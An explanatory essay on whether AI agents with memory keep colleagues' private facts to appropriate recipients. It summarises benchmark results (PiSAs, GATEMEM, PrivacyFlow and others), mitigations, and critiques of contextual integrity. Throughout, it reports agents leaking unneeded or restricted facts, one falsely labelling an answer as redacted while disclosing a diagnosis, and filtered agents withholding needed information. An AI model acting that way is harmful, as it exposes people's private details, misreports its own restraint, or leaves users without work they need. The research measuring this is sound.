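GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one reply to each task. With five replies to each, it wrongly revealed 25.1%. The rise is partly a result of the method, because the count can't fall as replies are added. A fact with a 2% chance of appearing in any one reply has a 55% chance of appearing in at least one of 40. This is still the right count for Sam, because he can't take a fact back once his landlord has read it.

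GPT-5 could usually tell which subject a task concerned, but not which facts within that subject the task needed. In messages to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those the office didn't need.

Other researchers may struggle to reproduce these results. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different test, partly because much of the released *CIMemories* data has empty labels. Some blanks may be deliberate, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left disputed cases unlabelled. Many memory items also make sense only alongside others, for instance when "he" refers to someone named several items earlier.

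### A team that shares one system

*PiSAs*, the test that Sam's case comes from, was designed for teams. Gupta and colleagues wrote 265 scenarios covering nine kinds of decision, including scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets, discharging hospital patients and clearing drone flights. Fixed rules determine the correct decision, and therefore which facts it requires. An unstable patient always stays in hospital, so the discharge coordinator needs only the doctor's report that the patient is unstable. If the patient is stable, the coordinator may also need to know whether he can walk unaided and has help at home.

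Each fact has two labels, one for whether the decision requires it and one for which members of the team may know it. Using a fact the task did not require is an appropriateness violation, and revealing a fact to a user who may not know it is a visibility violation. An assistant that told Maya about Sam's appointment would commit both, while one that told Priya when she was only booking a meeting might commit just the first.

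Gupta and colleagues tested eight models in each of three arrangements: a single agent for the whole team, one agent per employee under a coordinator, and one agent per employee with no coordinator. They told the agents to share only the absolute minimum. They ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as violated if it was violated in any run. A run failed if it contained a violation of either kind or missed a needed fact. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

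| Arrangement | Model | Appropriateness violations | Visibility violations | Completeness | Correct decisions | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Single agent | Astra | 19.3% | 100% | 90.6% | 76.3% | 100% |
| Coordinator | Fable 5.1 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% | 89.2% |
| Coordinator | Astra | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% | 84.4% |
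| No coordinator | Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| No coordinator | Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

The visibility score of 100% for a single agent is a convention. One agent serves everybody and has everybody's facts in its prompt, so the researchers count every restricted fact as exposed, whatever the model does with it. This also fixes the failure rate at 100%. Neither figure measures how well a model would keep Sam's reason from Maya.

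Averaged over the eight models, the measured appropriateness rate falls from 36.8% with a single agent to 26.4% with a coordinator and 19.0% without one. Agents that hold only their own user's facts have less to reveal, but they have to ask each other for what they need and often fail to get it. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and arrangement. The standard for passing is strict, because a scenario usually contains about twenty facts and a single slip fails the run.

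Scheduling meetings is the task closest to Maya's request. As a single agent, Fable 5.1 found the correct schedule in 96.7% of runs, but over the three runs it passed on 40.1% of the facts it should have left out. Astra's rate was almost the same, at 39.9%. These figures don't measure how often Maya would read the reason in a reply, because the researchers examined the summary that the agent writes before it decides, along with any messages between agents, and a later step could still drop the reason.

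The appropriateness labels are also stricter than the judgments of IT specialists. Three specialists reviewed each of 600 facts, and the labels matched their majority view on 86.5% of them. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the specialists would have allowed a fact that the label forbids, so some of the violations in the table are flows that IT specialists would accept. The visibility labels matched on 80.6%. The specialists reviewed only the IT scenarios, so the hospital and drone labels lack this check.

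Two small language models then checked whether each fact appeared in the agents' text. Their decisions matched those of human readers 88.7% of the time overall, and 85.0% of the time for the summaries, which are the source of all the single-agent rates. A gap of two or three points between the tested models is therefore too small to mean much.

The choice of scenarios affects the results even more. Gupta and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5, in one fixed setup, on scenarios adapted from AgentSocialBench, a test about social groups. Without a privacy instruction, it passed on 13% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 88% in the ticket-assignment scenarios of *PiSAs*. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an assistant would pass on inappropriate facts in a real office.

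### Why Sam's reason is hard to keep out

Some facts in *PiSAs*, such as a colleague's difficult breakup, have no bearing on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, passed on 0.2% of these. It passed on 35.7% of the private details, like Sam's appointment, that were attached to a fact the task needed. It did worst with facts that seem relevant to the decision but that the rules ignore, passing on 42.9% of them. Across all models and arrangements, the averages for the three kinds of fact, in the same order, were 1.6%, 35.9% and 53.0%.

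A model that never mentions breakups may therefore seem discreet but still tell Maya about the doctor. GPT-5 made a similar mistake with the financial aid office when it shared unnecessary facts that were also on the right subject.

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of helping GPT-5.6 Sol in the ticket-assignment scenarios. In their example, a colleague named Avi has an oncology appointment from 10 to 11. A note that the details were sensitive but the resulting constraint might matter lowered the violation rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.5%. Adding the plain statement that Avi is unavailable from 10 to 11 lowered it to 4.9%. The rate of correct decisions rose from 26.7% to 42.7%, though both of these rates have standard errors of seven or eight points.

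The agents that So and colleagues tested improved in the same way once they had the right login. Both results strengthen the case for storing Sam's hours and his reason as separate items, but somebody still has to work out the plain version. This is easy for an absence, and the software can do it when it saves the message, but it is harder for a fact whose later uses nobody can foresee.

### Where violations go when agents share a memory

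The results so far from *PiSAs* did not involve memory. The researchers then let agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol keep notes privately, in a store shared with the whole team, or both. They told the agents to write in the shared store only what every member was allowed to see, and "If in doubt, leave it out." These are the results with a coordinator.

| Memory | Messages per run | Appropriateness violations | Visibility violations | Completeness |
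|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 16.1% | 11.0% | 58.9% |
| Private notes | 12.3 | 13.7% | 10.1% | 54.3% |
| Shared notes | 5.7 | 12.4% | 34.8% | 66.4% |
| Both | 6.1 | 11.8% | 36.5% | 65.5% |

With shared notes, the agents gathered more of what they needed and sent fewer than half as many messages. But the privacy violations had moved into the notes, which held 34.1% of the facts that at least one team member wasn't supposed to see. Someone who audited only the messages would have missed this and concluded that memory improved privacy.

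The count treats a fact in the shared store as exposed even if no agent repeats it. It also covers only one task at a time, because the researchers emptied the memory after each run. The experiment therefore can't show how often an agent repeats a remark weeks later, which is the risk Sam faces.

### Changing permissions and deleted facts

*GATEMEM* (2026) uses longer histories, though each also covers only one fictional episode. Its 91 episodes take place in hospitals, offices, schools and households. On average, an episode has 223 turns and 13 people, who state facts, revise them, change who may know them and ask the agent to forget them. At 2,218 checkpoints, the researchers question the agent in the name of one of these people. The agent knows who is asking and has the relevant access rules, so it has less to work out than an assistant that must infer an office's unwritten norms.

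About a third of the questions come from people entitled to an answer, and *U* is the share of these that the agent answers correctly and in full. Another third ask for something the person may not have, and *A* is the share in which the agent leaks it or fails to restrict its answer. The rest concern facts that somebody has asked the agent to delete. *F* is the share of these in which the agent recovers or confirms the fact, or does anything other than reply that it has no such memory. The overall score is

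*U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*).

If the three outcomes were independent, this would be the chance of handling one question of each kind correctly. An agent that refuses everything scores zero. Take GPT-5.4 in the office episodes, with a search that considers the asker's role and the access rules. It answered 76.0% of legitimate questions, with *A* at 19.9% and *F* at 6.3%, so its score is

0.760 × (1 − 0.199) × (1 − 0.063) = 0.570.

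The table compares this with other kinds of memory for the same model and episodes. A-MEM and Mem0 are memory systems that developers can add to an agent.

| Memory | *U* | *A* | *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 48.3% |
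| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

With the full history, GPT-5.4 answered many more legitimate questions, but it also committed so many more access violations that its overall score was slightly lower. An office that cares more about leaks than missing answers should look at the separate columns, because the overall score is their product and doesn't show which one is low.

In most other settings the full history scored best, reaching 80.1% for GPT-5.4 in the medical episodes. In those episodes, adding access rules to the search cut access violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but also cut correct answers from 64.8% to 37.1%. The full history used about four times as much text per question as ordinary search in a comparison using the older GPT-4o-mini on the office episodes.

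Direct requests for forbidden facts caused fewer failures than indirect ones. In one medical episode, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. The agent should have refused to answer, but with A-MEM it labelled its answer as redacted and then said the chart was for the sexually transmitted infection. Office assistants will often face this kind of question, because colleagues ask things like "Is Sam at the dentist or is it something serious?"

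GPT-4o was the judge, and human checks changed no rate by more than 1.04 points, so judge errors are less of a concern here than in *PiSAs*. However, the episodes are fictional, and the models are older than the newest ones in *PiSAs*.

### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is an instruction. On a sample of 36 *PiSAs* scenarios, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator, the strictest instruction cut appropriateness violations from 45.6% to 17.6%, but it also cut completeness from 87.5% to 55.4%. The agents shared less of everything, but the proportional drop was larger for information they should have withheld.

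A vaguer instruction achieves less. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle one user's email, calendar and notes, in 986 sequences of about six tasks each. When a general instruction to preserve the user's privacy was added to three models' prompts, the share of tasks without a violation changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stayed at about 88%, while the average usefulness of the model's work, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.846 to 0.759.

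The wording probably explains much of this difference. A model that is bad at recognising private facts can still follow an order to leave out anything it doesn't need, but a general request for discretion depends on recognising them. The ICLR 2026 version of *CIMemories* reports that privacy instructions led models to share everything or nothing. If the model shared nothing, Maya wouldn't get Sam's hours either.

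### Training a model to be discreet

Training could in principle improve a model's judgement of what to pass on. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a method that rewards a model for completing a task with appropriate information and penalises it for revealing anything else. Microsoft compared this with having the model reason, before it replies, about which facts the task needs. It tested both methods on PrivacyLens, in which agents finish tasks such as answering an email. An outside model rated helpfulness out of 3.

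| Model | Leaks: untrained, reasoning, trained | Helpfulness: untrained, reasoning, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 28.8%, 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9%, 42.8%, 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 21.3%, 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |

Training Mistral kept most of the privacy gains from reasoning and restored the lost helpfulness, but training Llama did not reduce its leaks. These are all small models from 2025 or earlier, and a leak rate of about a third is still far too high for an office.

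Models also need to protect privacy on new material. Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyAlign, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on people's privacy judgements. As a single agent, it passed on 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 24.8% for the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training. With a coordinator, it passed on 1.3%, but only because it gathered almost nothing, with a completeness of 2.4%.

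Training a model for another purpose can undo its discretion. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering what it remembers, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes its assistant for helpfulness should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

### Checking each flow before it happens

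Other remedies leave the model unchanged and add a separate check. PrivacyChecker, also from Microsoft, has a model list the information flows in a planned message, with Nissenbaum's five parameters for each, and then allow or withhold each flow. In Microsoft's tests on PrivacyLens, this reduced the leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o. When OpenAI's o3 worked with live tools such as email, the check reduced the rate from 24.3% to 6.7% on tasks involving two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% on tasks involving three.

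Gupta and colleagues report a similar success for PrivacyChecker, which lowered a single agent's violations from 24.8% to 6.2%, while completeness fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. But the figures without PrivacyChecker come from their main runs, and the figures with it come from a smaller sample of scenarios. They also ran a sample of 36 scenarios with the same model and instruction but no filter, which gives a closer comparison. Privasis, the other filter in the table, is a small model that rewrites each message to remove private details.

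| Filter | Violations, single agent | Completeness, single agent | Violations, coordinator | Completeness, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 81.4% | 17.6% | 55.4% |
| PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 13.2% | 51.4% |
| Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 41.0% |

If the samples are comparable, the strict instruction had already achieved most of the reduction in violations, and the filters mainly removed useful facts. PrivacyChecker did better when the agent had no privacy instruction, reducing violations from 20.0% to 16.1% with no loss of completeness.

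Staab and colleagues' PrivacyFlow checks the whole plan before the agent acts, much as the test for Sam's appointment does. It records who supplied each piece of information, in what setting and for what purpose. It then estimates what each recipient already knows and could infer, and compares the flow with the norms. Finally, it lets the agent proceed, blocks the action or asks the user.

Without PrivacyFlow, between 13.0% and 52.9% of the sequences contained no violation, depending on the model. PrivacyFlow raised that share by 22 to 55 percentage points. It doesn't rely on users to notice leaks, which helps because they mostly wouldn't. Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the ordinary agents' leaks happened while the agent was completing the task successfully.

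PrivacyFlow reduces usefulness much more with some models than with others. Average usefulness fell only from 0.970 to 0.942 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 0.902 to 0.716 with DeepSeek V3.2. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell to 0.759, the same as under the privacy instruction, but this time the share of tasks without a violation rose to 96.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also took nearly four times as long per sequence. Much of the lost usefulness brought no gain in privacy. Of the 240 tasks that Gemini newly failed under PrivacyFlow, 201 had involved no leak in the first place, and in most of those the agent had left out something the task needed.

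The remaining leaks follow the pattern in *PiSAs*. Half of the 200 leaks the researchers examined came from sending more detail than the task required, such as giving a street address to someone who only had to confirm a postcode. The figures depend on one family of models, since Gemini models both created the fictional mailboxes and judged the results.

PrivacyFlow's questions to the user can raise the scores further. Staab and colleagues recalculated the share of sequences that were free of violations and at least half useful, accepting any disclosure the user had approved. The share rose from 67.8% to 79.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked the user questions in about a quarter of its tasks. It rose from 69.9% to 98.2% with GPT-5.4, which asked questions in 89.4% of its tasks. A language model played the user and approved nearly everything. In the office, many of these questions would go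 to Sam while Maya waited for her meeting, and after a week he would probably approve everything too.

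## Where the norms come from and who disputes them

In the tests of language models, researchers or other models wrote the norms as labels, but an office that installs an assistant has no such labels. Suppose Sam privately tells the assistant that he will be away for two weeks for an operation, so that it can arrange cover. Tom then asks it why Sam is away, because the team would like to send a card. People in some offices would tell him and people in others wouldn't, so the assistant's answer depends on where it gets its norm.

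### Borrowing from a familiar role

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum recommends taking the norms for an online activity from a familiar one. Where the match isn't obvious, she would choose an activity with the same purpose, even if it looks different. People use both search engines and libraries to pursue knowledge, so she would apply the norms of libraries to search engines, which would keep search histories strictly confidential and delete them promptly.

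A receptionist would tell Tom only that Sam is away. A friend of both men would probably mention the operation, and a manager's secretary might check with the manager first. The receptionist is the closest match by purpose, because the staff use the assistant to coordinate work.

An analogy also brings in norms that nobody wanted. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis describes having to hand over a driver's licence to get his son a library card. If Google is like a library, it could demand identification before every search. Likewise, a receptionist may tell the manager who came in late, and staff who like her discretion about operations may not want a machine with a permanent memory to report lateness as she does.

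Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, makes the deeper objection that norms lose their support when an evaluator moves them to another context. On Nissenbaum's account, norms deserve respect because they developed within a context and serve its purposes. The evaluator can also pick the comparison that gives the desired result. For example, a search engine could be compared to newspapers and the Yellow Pages, which are also public stores of information and have a norm of open access. Under that norm, a search company that tracked people's searches might seem to break nothing, and the evaluation would end before its ethical stage.

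Prégent accepts comparisons within a single context, such as judging a doctor's virtual assistant by the existing norms of health care. The office assistant is a similar case, because receptionists and secretaries already work in offices. The objection is more serious for Meta's Muse, which keeps files on the user's friends, because no established role in friendship involves doing that.

When no analogy fits, Nissenbaum derives norms from a setting's purpose. Her example is a politician's website that lets citizens reply, where no existing rule covers the digital traces visitors leave. People who expect the campaign to pass on their views will be guarded, which defeats the purpose of frank discussion, so the campaign shouldn't collect whatever it can. Similarly, an office needs staff to report absences early. If Sam expects his reasons to spread, he may report late or vaguely, so the assistant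 should not tell Tom what they are. This method avoids deciding what the assistant resembles, but it relies on a guess about how Sam would behave.

### Laws, policies and surveys

A law is explicit, and courts can enforce it. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that a lawful act can still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Norms also vary between communities in ways that a statute may miss.

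Laws can also lag behind technology. In the 2011 article, Nissenbaum argues that a 1988 American law on video rental records should cover films rented online, though she notes that it was unclear whether it did. Health privacy rules may bind Sam's clinic but not his employer's software. The assistant can treat the law as a minimum. It must refuse whatever the law forbids, but it still needs a norm for everything else.

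The office's own policy could answer Tom's question exactly, but the employer writes it and may want to know more about the staff than they wish to tell. Nissenbaum, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that paying for a service doesn't give someone the right to set its standards. People expect private hospitals to meet the standards of medicine, whatever their owners would find profitable. By the same reasoning, buying an assistant doesn't entitle an employer to decide alone what it may repeat. A policy that staff and managers wrote together would have a better claim to express the office's norms.

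Shvartzshnaider and Duddu treat surveys of what people expect as only a starting point, because preferences aren't norms. Patients may dislike a doctor's duty to report infections even though it serves the purposes of health care. Averages can also hide the objections of those with the most at stake. Diamantis cites a study by Martin and Nissenbaum in which women objected more than men to the use of marital status in job applications. Likewise, even if most of Sam's colleagues would welcome a card after an operation, Sam might not.

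### What the person wants and what the model thinks

The assistant could ask Sam. *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack, 2023) defends the view that privacy is personal control, which critics say legitimises collecting personal data. Control suits Tom's question well because Sam understands what a card involves and can say yes or no.

Consent works less well when Sam has to approve in advance everything the assistant might do with its memory. Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox. Hardly anyone will read or understand a notice that describes every flow, but a short one leaves out the details that matter. Patients also consent to surgery without grasping the details, but they can rely on doctors' training, certification and professional codes. Online, she argues, people have only their consent to protect them. Sam's consent would mean more if the office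 already limited what the assistant could do with its memory.

His wishes also count only where the norms give him a say. He can stop the assistant from telling Tom about the operation, but he can't require it to hide his absence from Priya, who has to record it.

The remaining source is the model's own judgment of what is appropriate, which is always available and covers cases nobody wrote a rule for. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, examined how consistent that judgment is. They had seven models rate how acceptable various information flows were. One set of 6,912 short descriptions concerned smart devices such as fitness trackers. Six of the models got 33 versions of each question, which combined 11 wordings with three orders of the possible answers. GPT-4o mini got nine versions.

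The six models' ratings varied considerably with the wording of the question. GPT-4o mini's ratings were steadier, though the order of the answers affected every model somewhat. The researchers kept only the information flows that got the same rating in most versions of the question. GPT-4o mini consistently disapproved of devices sharing information for advertising or storing it indefinitely, as people in earlier surveys had.

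To compare a model with an outside standard, they defined

Δ = E[*D*(*A*, *T*)],

where *A* is the model's rating of a flow, *T* is the expected rating, *D* is the distance between them, and E is the average over flows. The expected ratings can come from norms, surveys or statutes. A score of zero therefore shows only that the model agrees with the chosen standard. If that standard is a survey, the score inherits the survey's faults.

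These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, although models still gave varying labels to the same documents in Thornton and colleagues' 2026 test. Researchers can discard inconsistent answers, but an assistant still has to reply to Tom. It could ask itself the question in several wordings and, if the answers differ, ask Sam. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the norm is good, since a model can learn prejudices as reliably as good norms.

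### What tests of language models leave out

In their 2025 paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models has misapplied contextual integrity. They hold that a study measures privacy in Nissenbaum's sense only if it respects all four of her theses, and they check nine works published in 2023 and 2024 against each thesis.

| Thesis | Works that respect it | What the others do |
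|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 of 9 | Count leaks of sensitive or unneeded data, or breaches of law |
| Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social context | None | Treat a task as the context, and laws, directives or people's ratings as its norms |
| A norm has five parameters | 7 of 9 | Leave some out |
| People can judge the norms on ethical grounds | None | Accept the law or the ratings as final, or set the matter aside |

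Their first premise is that counting leaks does not measure violations of contextual integrity. One work counts private names and places that reach an outside model, and others count any fact that a task didn't need, but neither is automatically a violation. Two works test compliance with legal rules such as HIPAA, which is not the same as respecting privacy. CI-Bench is the exception because it tests whether models can judge information flows against norms. But some of its authors supplied the judgments, and they acknowledged that these might not reflect actual norms.

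A task, taken as the context, has no social purposes that could justify norms, so researchers rely on laws or survey answers, which have the weaknesses already described.

The last premise is that all nine works omit the ethical stage, so they count a new practice that breaks a custom as a violation even if it does good. For example, an assistant might tell the office's first-aider that a colleague has epilepsy. This may deserve approval even if it breaks a custom of not discussing colleagues' health, but under a test without the ethical stage, breaking the custom is enough to make it wrong.

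Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that none of the works checked whether rewording a question or reordering its options changed the result, though several averaged repeated answers to the same question. A model that tends to choose the first option could look permissive only because "acceptable" was listed first.

Some of these criticisms also apply to the later tests. *PiSAs*, *CIMemories* and *GATEMEM* all penalise agents for withholding what people need, so they don't equate privacy with saying nothing. But the appropriateness labels in *PiSAs* amount to data minimisation, though its visibility labels are closer to norms. *GATEMEM* measures compliance with rules, and the labels that GPT-5 wrote for *CIMemories* are simulated preferences. Scoring a model against any of these labels doesn't test whether the rule behind the label is a good one.

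The complaint about the order of options mostly doesn't apply to these tests, because they examine what an agent writes. Wording still matters, as *PiSAs* showed with its strictest privacy instruction. Running one instruction several times wouldn't reveal such an effect.

Defenders of simplified tests can reasonably answer the objection about ethics by saying that the office can choose the norm and the test can check whether the assistant follows it. A model that leaks a fact after reading an explicit rule against doing so is unlikely to do better with an unwritten rule. Fixed labels also let researchers compare models on thousands of cases, which they couldn't do if each label required a debate about the purposes of health care.

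Shvartzshnaider and Duddu concede much of this. They say the earlier work isn't obsolete, and parts of the framework can help check compliance or gauge preferences if researchers claim no more than that. They expect some readers to dismiss the dispute as semantic, and reply that the governance of these systems will depend on the distinction. An office might buy an assistant because it scored 95% for "contextual integrity" and conclude that it handles Sam's health information fairly. But the score might measure only how often it left out unneeded facts in somebody else's scenarios.

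### Whether two careful evaluators would agree

Critics of the theory itself are rare. Diamantis found 151 legal publications since 2019 that mention contextual integrity, but only ten of them discussed it critically and chose another framework.

Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, argues that most social norms are volatile and contested, especially where practices change quickly, as in privacy, so people favour whichever reading fits the values they already hold. Prégent illustrates this with American libraries after September 2001. The Library Bill of Rights kept borrowing records confidential, but the USA Patriot Act let the government obtain them. Nissenbaum treats confidentiality as the norm that should prevail because it protects free inquiry. Someone more worried about terrorism could favour government access and still claim to be applying her theory.

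The purposes of a context can be disputed in the same way. Nissenbaum says that American health care exists to relieve suffering, cure illness and promote health. Prégent notes that someone looking at how its market works might name speed and efficiency instead. It isn't clear whether an evaluator should use the values a context has or those it ought to have.

Diamantis adds that the ethical stage brings in freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and other values without ranking them. He thinks contextual integrity may not identify violations as clearly as a theory based on consent, under which a company that never disclosed a practice has plainly violated privacy. He also quotes an earlier review in which Birnhack objected that many stages of the analysis depend on the evaluator's own judgment. Birnhack still praised Nissenbaum's book as the beginning of a new privacy paradigm.

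In the 2011 article, Nissenbaum accepts that people argue endlessly over what makes a good newspaper or school, and takes these arguments as a sign that they believe in standards beyond profit. She has also conceded that the relevant norms sometimes cannot be found, but replied that rival theories do no better in those cases.

This is a fair defence, but it doesn't produce a verdict, which matters more in some cases than in others. Almost any evaluator would let Maya know Sam's hours but not his reason, while evaluators would disagree about Tom's card. An assistant can act on the clear cases and ask about the others. Rule's point still applies to the unclear cases, because whoever writes the assistant's instructions for them will tend to write what suits their own interests. That is a reason to have people with different interests write the instructions together.

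Prégent thinks the theory fails completely for technologies that transform a context's norms and values, because nothing stable remains to compare the technologies with. Nissenbaum later held that an evaluator can proceed without a precedent, but this still relies on the context's purposes, which may also be changing on Prégent's account. The objection seems exaggerated for an office assistant, since Sam's reasons for seeing a doctor or holding a job don't change because software remembers his appointments. It is more plausible for friendship, because people may come to treat their friends differently if everyone's agent keeps notes.

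### People who are absent when others settle the norms

A clear norm can still fail some of the people it covers. In *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, McDonald and Forte (2020) argue that judging privacy by norms mismeasures concerns that aren't the norm. They draw on two studies of open projects such as Wikipedia.

In one study, contributors described their fears. A medical student had stopped adding information about women's health because of hostile reactions. A woman from Iran asked "braver" friends from elsewhere to post for her when a subject might seem political. In the other study, the organisations that ran such projects saw anonymous posting mainly as a way to help newcomers join easily. Later analysis of Wikipedia's public mailing lists found that the views of vulnerable contributors seldom came up. The people with the strongest reasons for privacy avoided these discussions,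 where others were settling the norms.

McDonald and Forte trace the problem to Michael Walzer, whose spheres of justice inspired Nissenbaum's contexts. Walzer judged a society by its members' shared understandings. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that people hear less dissent the more completely one group dominates, so a very unjust society could easily pass his test.

Suppose an office's AI assistant tells any colleague which building someone is working in. Nearly everyone finds this useful, but Nadia, who is hiding from a violent former husband, does not. She keeps quiet because objecting would invite questions. A survey would find almost unanimous support, and an evaluator who looked only at custom would see nothing wrong.

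Nissenbaum replies with the ethical stage, in which the evaluator asks who loses from a practice and who gains power. In principle this covers Nadia, but only if the evaluator knows that people like her exist. McDonald and Forte argue that privacy research should treat vulnerability as a central concept from the start. In an office, the simplest safeguard is to let anyone hide their location without giving a reason. This uses personal control to correct a norm, and colleagues would have to do little more than make an occasional phone call.

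### What companies would do in court

Diamantis predicts what would happen if neutral judges applied contextual integrity as law in disputes between companies and individuals. He doesn't claim that it gives bad answers when its supporters apply it.

A company and its users would first dispute what the context is. Supporters of the theory compare people who use Google to researchers in a library. Google could reply that its users are customers, or part of what it offers advertisers. Vague and complicated standards favor the side with better lawyers and more experts, which would usually be the company. Companies also want much the same thing from case to case, while individuals have varied interests and little coordination. Because companies design the platforms, they shape how people use them before any dispute begins.

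Diamantis then argues that mistakes would accumulate in one direction. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again. If a judge wrongly permits one, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the norm that later judges apply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that judges wrongly permit 5% of the practices they should forbid, and that nobody ever reverses these decisions. After 20 such cases, the chance of at least one permanent loss is

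1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Precedent wouldn't help much, because a ruling about one context says little about another.

The argument is a prediction, and Diamantis offers no cases in which courts applied the theory and produced this result. He also allows that every rival may be worse, and that the current control-based rules are already eroding privacy. He suggests repairing the theory by giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values, or banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places. He doubts that the repaired theory would still be contextual integrity.

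According to Diamantis, the theory's creators have yet to answer their critics properly, but Nissenbaum's writings contain some replies. She rejects the idea that a company's business model defines the context, which weakens Google's argument about customers. In 2011 she also suggested holding companies to their own descriptions of themselves, so that a company that calls its service a university or a bank invites people to judge it by the norms of universities or banks. On this view, if a vendor advertises a discreet assistant, that assistant would have to meet the norms for a discreet human one.

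She has less to say about gradual change. Diamantis quotes her admission that the framework seems to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", and her hope that robust contexts will stop such shifts.

### Could default settings create the norms?

Neither Diamantis nor Nissenbaum discusses the default settings of agents with memories, so this example extends their arguments. Suppose a vendor ships an office assistant that, by default, tells staff why a colleague is absent whenever they ask. Most offices keep the default. After two years, staff expect to hear why people are away, and they say in a survey that they find this acceptable. The assistant now conforms to an entrenched norm that its own default created.

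A simple model shows why nobody might object along the way. Let *n* be how much the staff expect the assistant to reveal. With each update, the vendor sets the default slightly above this, by an amount *ε* too small for anyone to notice. Expectations then close a fraction *α* of the gap. After *k* updates,

*n*ₖ = *n*₀ + *kαε*.

If expectations catch up fully after each update (*α* = 1), ten updates shift them by 10*ε*, where *ε* is a change small enough to be overlooked in a single step. An evaluator who compares each new default with current expectations finds a difference of only *ε* each time. To see the whole change, the office needs a record of what its staff expected before the assistant arrived (*n*₀).

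Google told the American government, in comments that Nissenbaum quotes, that new internet services drive "rapid shifts in consumer expectations". Defaults for agents also change. Anthropic, for example, changed its rule for notes from private channels that become public. One change doesn't establish a trend, and nobody has measured whether such changes alter what staff accept.

The effect could also arise through model training. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suspect that models pick up their privacy judgments from the articles and conversations in their training data. If people write about assistants that freely explain other people's absences, later models may learn to treat this as normal. Researchers who use those models to label test cases would then conclude that the assistants behave well.

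Defaults can also make people stricter about what an agent may share. When ChatGPT had group chats, it kept personal memories out of them. People who got used to that might object to an office tool that repeated what they had told it in private.

Nissenbaum's distinction between entrenched and legitimate norms matters most here, because people may get used to a default that works against the purposes of the context. One such purpose is arranging cover, which the office can check by comparing how early and how fully staff report absences before and after the assistant begins giving reasons for them. If Sam now writes only "away Tuesday", an hour beforehand, the default is making cover harder to arrange, even if everyone surveyed accepts it.
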